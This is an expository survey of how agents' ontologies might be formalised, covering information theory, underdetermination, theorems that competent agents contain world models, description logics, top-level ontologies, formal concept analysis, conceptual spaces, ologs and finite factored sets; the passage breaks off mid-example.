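# Formalising ontologies: the building blocks of concepts in an agent's world-model

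## What an agent's ontology is and what a formal account must do

An agent's ontology is the set of basic units (variables, objects, kinds, relations) in which it expresses what it knows about the world. Researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are and how they reason, try to define those units precisely and explain why an agent would settle on some and not others. For example, most people treat a water bottle as a thing, but hardly anyone treats its left half as one, even though the left half is also a lump of plastic and water and a physicist could describe it just as exactly. Wentworth (2025), in *Three Kinds Of Ontological Foundations*, starts from this example and asks why real agents favour some ontologies over others.

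A world-model is whatever an agent uses to predict what it will observe and what its actions will do. Engineers use the term loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists video generators, learned simulators and models that predict observations and actions together, among others. Here a table of probabilities counts too. An observable is a variable whose values the agent can measure, or has agreed on with others. A latent variable is a variable that a model uses to explain the observables but that is not one of them. For a doctor, the cough and the thermometer reading are observables and the infection is latent. A concept is a unit of the ontology that the agent can use apart from the rest of its world-model. The doctor, for example, can use "infection" to choose a drug without consulting her beliefs about the weather. Several theories identify a concept with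 a latent variable or a group of latent variables.

### The tools, with two coins

Suppose a friend has two bags of bent coins. Coins from the heads bag land heads nine times in ten, and coins from the tails bag one time in ten. The friend picks a bag at random, takes two coins from it, tosses each once and reports how they fell, but keeps quiet about the bag. The two faces are the observables and the bag is a latent variable. The joint distribution is the list of probabilities for every combination of values:

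| First, second | If heads bag | If tails bag | Bag unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| heads, heads | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| heads, tails | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| tails, heads | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| tails, tails | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.41 |

When the bag is unknown, the coins are dependent. Seeing heads on the first raises the chance of heads on the second from 0.5 to 0.82. The coins are conditionally independent given the bag, meaning that once the bag is known, the first coin provides no further information about the second. The probability of two heads is then the product of the separate probabilities (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81), and the same holds for the other rows.

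Entropy is the average number of bits needed to state the value of a variable: H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x). Each coin taken alone is fair, so it has an entropy of 1 bit. The pair has 1.68 bits rather than 2 because the coins tend to agree. Conditional entropy is the entropy that remains once another variable is known. For the second coin given the first, it is 1.68 − 1 = 0.68 bits. Knowing one coin's value therefore reduces the entropy of the other by 0.32 bits, which is their mutual information. Given the bag, the mutual information between the coins is zero.

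Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how wrong a model is. If P is the true distribution and Q the model's, then D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x)/Q(x)), which is the average number of extra bits needed to encode outcomes of P with a code designed for Q instead of P. A model with two independent fair coins has an error of 0.32 bits here. This equals the mutual information because mutual information is the KL divergence from the joint distribution to the product of the separate ones. KL divergence is not symmetric, and swapping P and Q gives 0.38 bits. Researchers in this field mainly use it to measure how close a claim of independence is to being true. They use P's own probabilities to build a distribution in which the claim holds exactly, then calculate the KL divergence from P to that distribution.

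A Bayes net represents such claims as a graph. Each variable is a node, and each node has a table of probabilities that depends only on its parents, the nodes with arrows into it. Multiplying the tables gives the joint distribution. The coins and the bag form a fork, first ← bag → second, so their joint distribution is P(bag) × P(first | bag) × P(second | bag). Missing arrows encode the independence claims. Here, the lack of an arrow between the coins means that the bag accounts for all their agreement. Similarly, in a chain, A → B → C, A and C are independent given B. In a collider, A → B ← C, A and C are independent but generally become dependent once B is known. The arrows need not stand for causes. With only two variables, an arrow in either direction fits every possible joint distribution.

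### Same predictions, different units

The friend's reports fit at least two other models. In the copying model there is no bag. The first coin is fair, and the second lands the same way up with probability 0.82. The match model has a latent variable, match, which is true with probability 0.82 whatever the first coin does, and the first coin's face and match together determine the second coin's face. All three models give heads-heads, heads-tails, tails-heads and tails-tails the probabilities 0.41, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.41, so no number of further reports, each from a fresh draw, will distinguish them. An agent who could look inside the bags might be able to tell the models apart, but that agent would have an additional observable.

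Quine (1975), in *On empirically equivalent systems of the world*, raised this problem for scientific theories. If we swap the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a theory, the new text contradicts the old one, since it affirms things about "electrons" that the old one denies, yet both imply the same observations. Quine did not regard the two texts as real rivals. As Johannesson (2022) recounts in *Quine's Underdetermination Thesis*, he thought that the person in the street would call them the same theory in different words. He cared about the stricter thesis that there are rivals which no redefinition of predicates, however devious, can reconcile. He left open whether this thesis is true.

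Johannesson answers it for all consistent theories that have a mechanically checkable set of axioms and posit infinitely many theoretical entities (numbers are enough). The construction renames the theory's numbers, adds an axiom that nothing falls under the old name, adds a fresh copy of arithmetic, and then adds a statement in that arithmetic that everything so far is consistent. By a corollary of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the original theory cannot interpret the result, so the two differ in more than wording. Nobody would want to adopt such a rival, so the proof is a limited worry for anyone who studies actual agents. The coin example is perhaps more troubling because all its models are reasonable. The bag is also more than another name for the match. Someone who has seen both faces knows the match for certain but is still uncertain about the bag by 0.26 bits on average, so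 the bag can't be defined in terms of faces and matches.

Nelson Goodman's invented predicate "grue" shows that the difficulty arises even with single words. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, a thing is grue if someone examines it before a future time t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The same observations thus support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally, but the two hypotheses predict different colours for emeralds first examined after t.

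"Grue" can't be ruled out just because its definition mentions a time, since whether it does depends on which words a language takes as basic. In a language whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen" (blue if examined before t, green otherwise), the definition of "green" has to mention a time: something is green if it is examined before t and grue, or not so examined and bleen. The two languages are exactly symmetric, so no test of grammar or meaning favours one over the other. Goodman's answer was that people prefer "green" because it is entrenched, meaning that they have used it, or words with the same extension, in many more past predictions. This seems right as a description of what people do, but it doesn't help much in working out how an agent without that history would categorise the world, or whether it would end up with our predicates.

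The coins have a similar symmetry. We can start with the two faces and define a match as "both heads or both tails", or start with the first face and the match and define heads on the second coin as "first heads and a match, or first tails and no match". Here the probabilities do distinguish the vocabularies, because the first face and the match are independent while the two faces are not. But a rule of preferring independent variables would select the second, odder vocabulary, and any such rule needs its own justification.

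### What an agent's behaviour reveals

Agents act as well as predict, and competent action may constrain their ontology more than prediction does. A prior question is whether intelligent behaviour needs internal representation at all. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that it does not, and that the world is its own best model. If he was right, there might be no ontology to study.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent which is good at enough goals cannot avoid having a world-model. Their environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities never change, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent sees the state in full and acts deterministically on whatever goal it receives. A goal is a sequence of up to n steps, such as "reach this state eventually, then be in that one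 at the next moment", or several such sequences joined by "or". The agent counts as competent if, for every goal of this kind, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. Let p be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Then anyone who can query the agent can recover an estimate of p with an error of at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

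With p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.105 for goals of depth 51 and at most about 0.01 for goals of depth 5,001.

The method recovers p by offering the agent a choice between two goals. Over a fixed number of tries of the action, the chosen next state must follow either at most k times or more than k times. Each goal requires a different opening move, so the agent's first action shows which goal it is pursuing. As k rises, a competent agent switches from the second goal to the first somewhere near the expected count, and the switching point gives the estimate of p.

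The theorem requires goals with more than one step. Richens and colleagues also show that an agent can be optimal for goals about the next moment even if its policy contains no information about the transition probabilities. The uniform standard of competence may matter less in practice than in the proof, though. They trained agents in a random environment of 20 states and 5 actions, and although every agent failed completely at some goals, the average error of the recovered model shrank roughly as 1/√n.

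Later papers relax or sharpen the assumptions. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a non-optimal deterministic policy without memory will always exceed any given failure rate on some sufficiently deep goal. The paper therefore certifies an agent one transition at a time, with an error of order 1/n plus order δ. This procedure needs a reference value for the transition probability, so it is better suited to auditing an agent in a known environment than to discovering an unknown one. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Richens, 2026) concludes that agents that learn only how valuable their actions are also encode a unique and accurate model of the dynamics, if they are trained on a rich enough set of reward functions.

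*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise and see only part of the state, provided δ is below one half. The result covers even an agent to which all states look the same, because the goals still refer to the true states. To choose between goals, the agent has to know the odds of achieving each one, though it can achieve a goal without observing that it has done so. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred only to observations, an agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. This seems to be the most important caveat for the study of ontologies, since the recovered model contains those states because whoever wrote the goals defined them in terms of those states.

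Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, require much less of the agent and get an exact number. They consider an environment with n states and m actions, and an observer who starts from complete ignorance (a uniform distribution over all possible transition probabilities). The observer then learns which deterministic, memoryless policy is optimal for a single reward function, which can be any non-constant function of the state. From this, the observer gains exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment. There are mⁿ such policies, and almost every environment has exactly one optimal policy. Each policy is optimal in an equal share of the environments, because swapping the labels of actions turns any policy into any other. Learning which one is optimal therefore narrows the possibilities by a factor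 of mⁿ. For 20 states and 5 actions, the observer gains about 46 bits, while specifying the environment takes 1,900 independent real numbers. The result covers only optimal policies in fully visible environments, and Harwood and colleagues leave agents that randomise, remember past states or are merely good for later work.

These theorems answer Brooks's doubt, at least in these settings. An agent that is competent across many long-range goals carries a lot of information about its environment, and an agent with a single goal carries some. But neither theorem identifies the units. Richens and colleagues take the set of states as given and recover the probabilities of moving between them, and Harwood and colleagues state that they make no claim about the form of the model. The two coins have the same four possible states whether the agent thinks in terms of each coin's face, or of the first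 coin's face and whether the two match. Richens and colleagues also note that if a state consists of two variables, the transition probabilities almost never determine which of the two influences the other within a single moment.

### Reasons for preferring an ontology

If neither prediction nor competent behaviour determines the units, we need some other reason to choose them. Wentworth sorts the arguments he knows into three clusters.

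One cluster consists of guarantees of translation. An agent may want units that correspond to those of other agents, because most words are useless unless speaker and hearer attach them to roughly the same thing. It may also want units that will survive its own learning, so that goals it states today still make sense after its world-model has changed. The theory of natural latents, which Wentworth helped to develop, gives conditions under which two agents with the same predictions can be sure that their units correspond. Its answer to the coin problem is that some latent variables are safe to talk about and others are not, which does not imply that the bag is more real than the match.

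Another cluster appeals to the structure of the environment. In a gas, small errors in measuring the molecules grow so fast that soon only a few summaries, such as temperature and pressure, can be used for prediction. Any agent that deals with gases at our scale will find these summaries useful, whatever its goals. Wentworth's own Telephone Theorem, which describes what information survives a long chain of intermediaries, is also in this cluster. Such arguments apply directly to the bottle, because its parts move together when someone picks it up. But showing that some information persists does not show how to divide it into units. One commenter on the post adds that we would still need to explain what makes something the same object at a later time, or what makes two things instances of the same kind.

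The remaining cluster relies on the structure of minds. Perhaps most ways of building a system that performs well lead to the same interfaces between its parts, so that very different training processes would produce equivalent representations. Wentworth notes that this premise might be false. The same commenter is less hopeful about this route because human concepts divide up differently from one context to the next, unlike an interface with a fixed role in a computation.

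Wentworth would ideally pursue all three and find that they give the same answer, which would be strong evidence that the units are natural. Agreement would also guard against someone adjusting a criterion until it returns the concepts they already had, which is usually possible with a single criterion.

A further comment on the post proposes a fourth foundation, ease of understanding. Of the many programs that behave identically from the outside, some are clean and others are a tangle of long functions that each do ten jobs. The commenter expects that even a superintelligent programmer would rather reason about the clean ones, and that some quantity independent of human taste measures the difference. An ontology could do well on the other three foundations and still be hard to understand. Training rewards performance, so unless examining itself helps an agent perform better, there is little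 reason to expect its internals to be easy to follow. Ease of understanding still matters to a person who wants to check what the agent is doing. The proposal is the least developed of the four, since the commenter doesn't define the quantity, and it isn't obvious that any such quantity is independent of who is doing the understanding.

### Checks for any proposal

Formal proposals have such different starting points that they are hard to compare directly. Five questions apply to all of them, and the coins give a simple case of each.

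1. What must someone supply before the method starts? It may be a list of variables, a probability distribution, a set of possible worlds or a body of data. An account that begins with "first face" and "second face" has already had part of the carving done for it.

2. Do the units exist in realistic cases? Suppose a definition asks for a variable that one can read off with certainty from either coin alone. All four outcomes have positive probability, so the only such variable is a constant, which is no use to anyone. Strict definitions often fail like this as soon as there is noise.

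3. Are the units unique? The bag and the match both explain the reports. If a definition admits several answers, one needs to know whether they are at least translations of one another.

4. Does the account tolerate approximation? Raise the chance of two heads from the heads bag from 0.81 to 0.82, leaving each coin's own odds alone, and the coins are no longer exactly independent given the bag. The error is only about 0.004 bits. A useful theorem should still say something about this case, with a bound that does not blow up as the number of variables grows.

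5. Can anyone compute the units? The joint distribution of N coins has 2ᴺ − 1 free numbers, which for 300 coins is more than 10⁹⁰, and a search over every latent variable that might explain them is harder still. A definition that no one can compute may serve as a standard, but then somebody has to supply an approximation and show how far it strays.

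## Writing the categories down by hand: logic, concept lattices and conceptual spaces

The oldest way to fix a set of units is for a designer to write them down. Computer scientists have done this for decades, and they call the resulting document an ontology too. *A Translation Approach to Portable Ontology Specifications* (Gruber, 1993) defines an ontology as "an explicit specification of a conceptualization", a definition that textbooks still repeat. A conceptualisation is a simplified view of the world for some purpose, consisting of the objects and relations that someone assumes to exist.

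Gruber wanted separately built programs to share knowledge. If a company offers a planning program over a network, its customers have to know what "resource" and "event" mean in the program before they can send it a problem. In Gruber's account, an agent commits to an ontology if its observable actions are logically consistent with the definitions. It doesn't have to store its knowledge in those terms. The ontology therefore constrains what goes in and out of the agent, but the agent's world-model could use quite different units. Commitment also guarantees only consistency, so a committed program may still be unable to answer a given question. Gruber says a shared ontology leaves open how a group comes to agree on a conceptualisation and how to define terms outside their context of use.

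### Description logics

Most ontologies of this kind now use a description logic, a restricted form of logic for talking about individuals, classes (sets of individuals) and properties (two-place relations). The textbook section *16.3 Ontologies and Knowledge Sharing* explains how the Web Ontology Language, OWL, works. The designer writes a terminological part, which says what the symbols mean and rarely changes. Users then add an assertional part, which says what is true at the moment. An apartment building, for example, gets this definition:

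ApartmentBuilding ≡ ResidentialBuilding ⊓ (numberOfUnits = moreThanTwo) ⊓ (ownership = rental)

The symbol ⊓ means all three conditions hold. A further axiom makes residential buildings a subclass of buildings. If a user records that 12 Elm Street is a residential building with more than two rented units, a program called a reasoner can infer that it is an apartment building and therefore a building.

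Mistakes in such an ontology often don't show up as contradictions. Another axiom restricts numberOfUnits to residential buildings. If someone enters a number of units for a cruise ship, the reasoner infers that the ship is a residential building, unless the designer has declared that nothing can be both. OWL also allows two names to refer to one thing. Each building has only one value for ownership, so if one clerk enters a building as rental and another enters it as owner-occupied, the reasoner concludes that "rental" and "ownerOccupied" are the same value, unless somebody has declared them different. The reasoner then classifies every owner-occupied block with more than two units as an apartment building.

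The logic specifies exactly what follows from the definitions, but some terms have to be left undefined. The textbook's example never defines ownership, and according to the textbook the system "has no idea what ownership actually means". If we read "ownership" as the type of heating and "rental" as gas, every inference is still valid, much as in Quine's swap of "electron" and "molecule". Loebe (2015), in *Ontological Semantics*, finds a "vicious circularity" in how engineers use ontologies to check that two formal systems mean the same thing by their terms. The ontologies are also written in formal languages, and engineers then test for sameness of meaning by formal equivalence. Loebe proposes a semantics in which symbols refer directly to entities of any kind, without first encoding them as sets. This may stop the mathematics from adding commitments that the designer never intended, but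 somebody still has to choose the entities.

### Top-level ontologies

An ontology of buildings assumes we already know what a physical object is. A top-level ontology supplies such general categories, so that ontologies of buildings, diseases and aircraft parts can fit together. The most prominent is Basic Formal Ontology (BFO). Otte, Beverley and Ruttenberg's *Basic Formal Ontology* (2021) counts 38 classes in BFO and over 350 projects that use it. *Capabilities* (2024) reports about 600 projects and says the US Department of Defense and intelligence agencies have adopted BFO as a baseline standard. BFO's main rival, DOLCE, comes from a group of mostly Italian researchers.

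Both ontologies separate things that are wholly present whenever they exist, such as a cat, from things that unfold over time, such as a tennis match. In BFO, as Otte and colleagues describe it, an object is a material entity that has causal unity and belongs to a type whose instances are maximal with respect to that unity. The left half of a bottle isn't maximal, and so isn't an object, because whatever holds it together also holds it to the right half. But the designer has to judge what counts as causal unity, and BFO lets some things belong to more than one of the classes object, object aggregate and fiat object part (a part marked off by a boundary that people draw).

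DOLCE and BFO differ on what a table is. For the special issue that *Foundational ontologies in action* introduces, the developers of several top-level ontologies modelled the same set of cases. In one case, somebody replaces a leg of a wooden table and later demolishes the table, leaving the wood. *DOLCE* (Borgo, Ferrario and colleagues, 2023) models the wood as constituting the table, a relation BFO does not have.

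| | DOLCE | BFO |
|---|---|---|
| Table intact | A table and an amount of wood in the same place | A portion of wood that has a table function |
| Leg replaced | Same table, different amount of wood | Same portion of wood, with one part changed |
| Table demolished | The table ceases to exist and the wood remains | The wood loses its table function |

Guarino, who helped to create DOLCE, calls this a "radical difference" in *BFO and DOLCE* (2017). It is hard to think of an observation that would settle it, since both models give the wood the same location at every moment. The two camps also lack a shared test, because BFO's developers aim to describe reality as the sciences find it, while DOLCE's aim to make explicit the categories already present in language, thought and social practice. Guarino judges a distinction mainly by how well it reflects the way people talk. Toyoshima et al., in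 *The interconnection between artifacts and realizables entities*, face the same choice with a lump of clay and a pot. They set out three views and adopt one as an assumption, partly because it makes their analysis easier to explain.

A top-level ontology can also be too narrow for its users. *gUFO* (2026), which presents a rival ontology, objects that BFO has no way to treat types themselves as things one can describe, and suggests that this could cause difficulties in social domains. Such schemes usually fail in this way, when someone has a case that fits none of the categories well.

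### Formal concept analysis

Formal concept analysis gives the designer less to do. Rudolf Wille, a German mathematician, introduced it in 1982 as a way to compute concepts from a table of objects and their attributes. Take three animals:

| | Bird | Flies | Lays eggs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow | yes | yes | yes |
| Penguin | yes | no | yes |
| Bat | no | yes | no |

For any set A of objects, let A′ be the set of attributes that they all share. For any set B of attributes, let B′ be the set of objects that have them all. A formal concept is a pair (A, B) with A′ = B and B′ = A. The set A is its extent (what falls under the concept) and B is its intent (what those things have in common). We can start with any set of objects and close it. The penguin alone has the attributes bird and lays eggs. The sparrow has both of these as well, so the closed pair is sparrow and penguin with bird and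 lays eggs. The whole table yields four concepts:

| Extent | Intent |
|---|---|
| Sparrow, penguin, bat | (none) |
| Sparrow, penguin | Bird, lays eggs |
| Sparrow, bat | Flies |
| Sparrow | Bird, flies, lays eggs |

These concepts form a lattice when ordered by their extents, which means that any two have a narrowest concept above them and a broadest one below. For example, "sparrow" is the broadest concept below both "egg-laying bird" and "flier". Birds and egg-layers are not separate concepts here, because every bird in the table lays eggs and every egg-layer is a bird. If we add a platypus, which lays eggs but is not a bird and does not fly, a fifth concept appears, covering the sparrow, the penguin and the platypus.

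If we give the three animals a fourth attribute, "black and white", which only the penguin has, the number of concepts rises from four to six. One new concept contains only the penguin. The other, at the bottom of the lattice, has all four attributes and contains no animals, because none of them both flies and is black and white. The animals haven't changed, so the new concepts come from the choice of attributes. If the designer allows every attribute that can be built from the first three, including "flies or is not a bird", then all eight sets of animals are extents of concepts, and the method no longer gives any reason to prefer one grouping to another.

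Under the closure rule, a single error in the original table can change the set of concepts. If someone forgets to mark the sparrow as a bird, the four concepts become six. Large tables are also a problem because n objects and n attributes can generate up to 2ⁿ concepts, which is more than a million for a 20 by 20 table. Practitioners can prune the lattice, but the definition of a formal concept gives no criterion for choosing which concepts to keep.

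### Conceptual spaces

A table of yes-or-no attributes also has no natural place for similarity, such as orange being closer to red than to blue. Peter Gärdenfors, a Swedish cognitive scientist, proposed in a 2000 book that concepts are regions in a space whose axes are quality dimensions such as temperature, weight, pitch and brightness. *Formalising Concepts as Grounded Abstractions* (2021) recounts that he called dimensions integral if an object with a value on one must also have a value on the other, and separable otherwise. Hue and brightness are integral, and together with saturation they form the domain of colour. DOLCE's designers used this idea in their treatment of qualities. When a red flower turns brown, its colour remains the same quality but moves from one region of colour space to another.

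Gärdenfors defines a natural property as a convex region of a domain, meaning that anything between two instances is also an instance. If two shades both count as red, so does every shade between them. *From Conceptual Spaces to Quantum Concepts* (2024) gives his two reasons for requiring convexity. Experiments on how people divide up colours support it, and convex regions are easy to learn. A full concept such as "apple" combines properties from several domains, with weights for how much each one matters. Goodman's "grue" is not a natural property because it mixes colour with time, though it would be one for someone whose dimensions already ran from grue to bleen.

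Convex regions can also come from prototypes, which are typical examples. *Conceptual Spaces for Cognitive Architectures* (2017) notes that n prototypes divide the space into n convex cells when each point is assigned to its nearest prototype. With ordinary straight-line distance, a point x is at least as close to prototype p as to prototype q when |x − p|² ≤ |x − q|². Expanding both sides and cancelling |x|² leaves 2x·(q − p) ≤ |q|² − |p|². This is linear in x, so the points that satisfy it form a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. Each cell is an overlap of such half-spaces, and an overlap of convex sets is convex, so each cell is convex.

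The results depend on how the designer scales the axes. Suppose a typical lime is 5 cm across with a sweetness of 1, and a typical orange is 8 cm across with a sweetness of 3. A new fruit is 6 cm across with a sweetness of 3. Its squared distance is 1 + 4 = 5 from the lime and 4 + 0 = 4 from the orange, so it counts as an orange. If the designer halves the sweetness scale, the squared distances become 2 and 4, and it counts as a lime.

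Which regions count as convex also depends on how distance is defined. For separable dimensions, researchers often use the Manhattan metric, which adds up the differences on each dimension. *Formalized Conceptual Spaces with a Geometric Representation of Correlations* (2018) points out that the only convex sets are then boxes with sides parallel to the axes. Consider "child" as a region of age and height. A four-year-old of 100 cm and a twelve-year-old of 150 cm are both children, and by the Manhattan metric a four-year-old of 150 cm lies between them. A convex concept therefore has to include this improbable child, and it can't represent the correlation between height and age. *A Thorough Formalization of Conceptual Spaces* (2017) weakens the requirement so that the region need only be star-shaped, meaning that everything between a central point and any instance is also an instance. This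 fits the example better but rules out fewer regions, and convexity was originally appealing because it ruled out many.

*The Extreme Points of Fusions* (2024), a paper in economic theory, partly derives convexity. It objects that Gärdenfors assumes either the convex regions or the prototypes, and argues that a decision-maker who can acquire or process only limited information does best by sorting the possible states into convex bins with one representative each. This explains why an agent with limited capacity might have categories with prototypes. The space of states and its geometry are still inputs, however, and the lime and the orange show how much depends on them.

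### Ologs

Spaces and lattices describe one agent's concepts, but translation needs a way to compare two sets of concepts. *Ologs* (Spivak and Kent, 2011) uses category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies structures through the maps between them. An olog, short for ontology log, is a diagram of boxes and arrows with English labels. Each box is a type of thing, such as "a person", and each arrow is a function, which gives every instance of one type exactly one instance of another. "Has as mother" can be an arrow from "a person" to "a woman", but "has as child" can't be an arrow from "a father" to "a child", because a father may have several children. *Knowledge Representation in Bicategories of Relations* (2017) develops a variant that allows arbitrary relations, to connect ologs with description logics.

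An olog also contains facts, which are declarations that two paths through the diagram always end at the same thing. Suppose a hospital's olog has the arrows patient → doctor → ward and a direct arrow patient → ward. Declaring the two paths equal means that every patient is in their own doctor's ward. A plain graph of boxes and arrows can't express this.

A translation between ologs is a functor, a map that sends types to types and arrows to arrows or paths, and keeps equal paths equal. Take a school's olog with pupil → teacher → classroom and a direct arrow pupil → classroom. If every pupil sits in their teacher's classroom, we get a functor from the hospital's olog by sending patient to pupil, doctor to teacher and ward to classroom. If some pupils sit elsewhere, the two paths from pupil to classroom differ, and we can see exactly which of the hospital's equations the map fails to preserve.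 This check is an advantage over a glossary, which can be wrong without anyone noticing. But a functor can relate a hospital to a school, so preserving structure isn't enough to show that two ontologies are about the same things, and a person has to read the labels to find that out.

Spivak and Kent acknowledge this limit. Their rules ensure that an olog is structurally sound but leave its truth to the author. In one of their examples, every marriage has one man and one woman. A reader who recognises other marriages will call that olog wrong, but Spivak and Kent regard the dispute as a discrepancy between world-views. *Gene ologs* (2019), which applies the method to a large biological vocabulary, likewise presents one of its diagrams as its author's view and notes that the diagram ignores genes with RNA genomes.

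### Why not let the designer choose?

For many purposes, the designer can choose the categories. Hospitals that exchange records need a common vocabulary, and it hardly matters whether that vocabulary treats a table as identical to its wood, as long as everyone follows the same convention. Researchers in agent foundations, however, study agents that have learned their world-models, so nobody wrote down the units. In *Towards building blocks of ontologies*, Daniel C describes identifying an agent's ontology as a bottleneck for many problems in agent foundations and AI alignment, and begins with a neural network whose activations we can observe. We could label its neurons with classes from BFO, but we couldn't assume that these were the network's own categories without some independent reason to think that it divides the world in the same way.

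Stipulated units also can't support predictions about agents in general. If two engineers both give their systems the concept "bird", they may agree only because they share a history, as with Goodman's entrenched predicates. Stipulated units don't cover cases nobody has met yet, either. An apartment-building ontology can't classify a new form of ownership until its designer revises it, whereas an agent that learns on its own has to make such revisions itself.

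A derivation also needs inputs, and the same choices can be hidden in them. The animals' attributes determined their concepts, and the axes determined which fruit was an orange. A more ambitious theory would therefore have to start before anyone has chosen the attributes or the axes.

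## Deriving variables from a bare set of possible worlds: factored sets

Most formal theories of concepts start from a list of variables. Condensation, for example, needs given variables, each of which answers a question that the agent must be able to answer. Causal inference also starts from given variables. The computer scientist Judea Pearl showed how to infer some of the arrows in a causal graph from a table of probabilities, but someone has to choose the table's columns first. Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, argues that much of the result depends on this choice. Someone may reason correctly about the wrong variables, as a doctor might after misidentifying a symptom.

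Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, starts one step earlier, with a finite set of possible worlds and a probability for each. The worlds are labels with no built-in properties. We could treat every question about which world is the actual one as a variable. But many of these variables would determine one another, and Pearl's method works badly when they do. It searches for a graph that implies every independence in the data and no others. Suppose the variables are the temperature in Celsius, the temperature in Fahrenheit and ice-cream sales. Once we know either temperature, the other adds no information about sales, so the graph can't have an arrow between sales and either temperature. But a graph without those arrows implies that sales are independent of temperature. Garrabrant therefore replaces the graph with a factored set.

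### Questions and factors

A partition of a set divides it into non-empty parts that cover it without overlapping. We can read a partition as a question about the world, with one part for each possible answer. For example, if there are four worlds, labelled 00, 01, 10 and 11, the question "What is the first bit?" has the parts {00, 01} and {10, 11}. "What is the second bit?" has the parts {00, 10} and {01, 11}. "Do the bits differ?" (the XOR of the bits) has the parts {00, 11} and {01, 10}. The four worlds have fifteen partitions in all, including the trivial one, whose single part represents the only possible answer.

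A factorisation is a set of non-trivial partitions such that choosing one part from each always picks out exactly one world. The partitions by first bit and by second bit form a factorisation. For example, "the first bit is 1" and "the second bit is 0" leave only the world 10. The first bit and the XOR also form one, and "the first bit is 1" and "the bits differ" again leave only 10. All three partitions together do not, because no world has both bits equal to 1 and the bits differing. A factored set is a set together with one of its factorisations, and the partitions in that factorisation are its factors.

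The four worlds have four factorisations:

| Factors | What they ask |
|---|---|
| One factor with four parts (the trivial factorisation) | Which world is it? |
| First bit, second bit | What is each bit? |
| First bit, XOR | What is the first bit, and is the second the same? |
| Second bit, XOR | What is the second bit, and is the first the same? |

We can think of the factors as independent choices that together determine the world. The number of worlds is the product of the number of parts in each factor, here 2 × 2 = 4. A set with a prime number of worlds therefore has only the trivial factorisation.

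### History and time

The history of a question is the smallest set of factors that determines its answer. To test whether some factors are enough, take any two worlds and build a third that agrees with the first on those factors and with the second on the rest. If the question always has the same answer in the third world as in the first, the factors are enough. For example, suppose the factors are the two bits and the question is their XOR. To test the first bit alone, take the first bit from 00 and the second from 11, which gives 01. The XOR is 0 in 00 but 1 in 01, so the first bit isn't enough. By symmetry, neither is the second, so the history of the XOR contains both bits.

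The histories depend on the factorisation:

| Question | History if the factors are the two bits | History if the factors are the first bit and the XOR |
|---|---|---|
| First bit | First bit | First bit |
| Second bit | Second bit | First bit, XOR |
| XOR | First bit, second bit | XOR |

Two questions are orthogonal if their histories have no factor in common. One question is before another if its history is a subset of the other's, and strictly before it if the other's history includes at least one more factor. When the factors are the two bits, the bits are orthogonal and each is strictly before the XOR. When the factors are the first bit and the XOR, the first bit is strictly before the second. Under the trivial factorisation, all three questions have the same history, so none is strictly before another.

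Roughly, X is before Y if the question X has to be settled in the course of settling Y, and this definition doesn't refer to clock time. Garrabrant shows that "before" could be defined from orthogonality alone, because X is before Y exactly when everything orthogonal to Y is also orthogonal to X.

Orthogonality also has a conditional version, for when we know the answer to a third question. If we learn that the bits agree, only 00 and 11 remain. A set of factors can now serve as a history only if taking those factors' values from one remaining world and the other factors' values from another always gives a remaining world. The first bit alone fails, since the first bit of 00 and the second bit of 11 give 01. Within the remaining worlds, the history of each bit therefore contains both factors, so the bits are no longer orthogonal. A Bayes net represents the same situation as a collider, first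 → XOR ← second.

### Independence in every distribution

Probabilities enter through the factors. A distribution respects the factorisation if the probability of each world is the product of the probabilities of the parts that contain it, one part per factor. What Garrabrant calls the fundamental theorem of finite factored sets then says that X and Y are orthogonal given Z if and only if

P(x ∩ z) · P(y ∩ z) = P(x ∩ y ∩ z) · P(z)

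for all answers x, y and z and for every distribution that respects the factorisation. In other words, orthogonal questions are the ones that stay independent however we set the odds of the factors.

For example, let the factors be the two bits, and let the second bit be 1 with probability q. The bits differ with probability q if the first bit is 0 and 1 − q if it is 1. These probabilities are equal when q = 0.5, so the first bit is then independent of the XOR. At any other value of q, the first bit and the XOR are dependent (unless the first bit is certain), so they are not orthogonal, and their independence at q = 0.5 is a coincidence.

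The harder half of the proof shows that independence in every distribution implies orthogonality. Garrabrant treats the probability of each part as an unknown, so the probability of any event is a polynomial in these unknowns. If the independence equation holds for all positive values of the unknowns, its two sides must be the same polynomial. Polynomials break down into irreducible factors in only one way, much as whole numbers break down into primes, and this implies that the histories of X and Y are disjoint.

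### Working out which bit came first

Suppose a sender transmits a bit that is 1 with probability 0.2, and a noisy line flips one bit in ten. An analyst knows the frequencies of the four outcomes but not which bit is the original and which is the copy.

| First, second | Probability | Bits differ? |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.72 | no |
| 0, 1 | 0.08 | yes |
| 1, 0 | 0.02 | yes |
| 1, 1 | 0.18 | no |

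The bits are dependent, so a causal graph over them needs an arrow, and either direction fits the table perfectly. The factored-set method also includes their XOR, which is 1 when the bits differ, as a variable. The bits differ in 10% of cases whether the first bit is 0 (0.08 out of 0.80) or 1 (0.02 out of 0.20), so the first bit is independent of the XOR. The second bit is not independent of the XOR, since the bits differ in 31% of cases when the second bit is 1 and in under 3% when it is 0.

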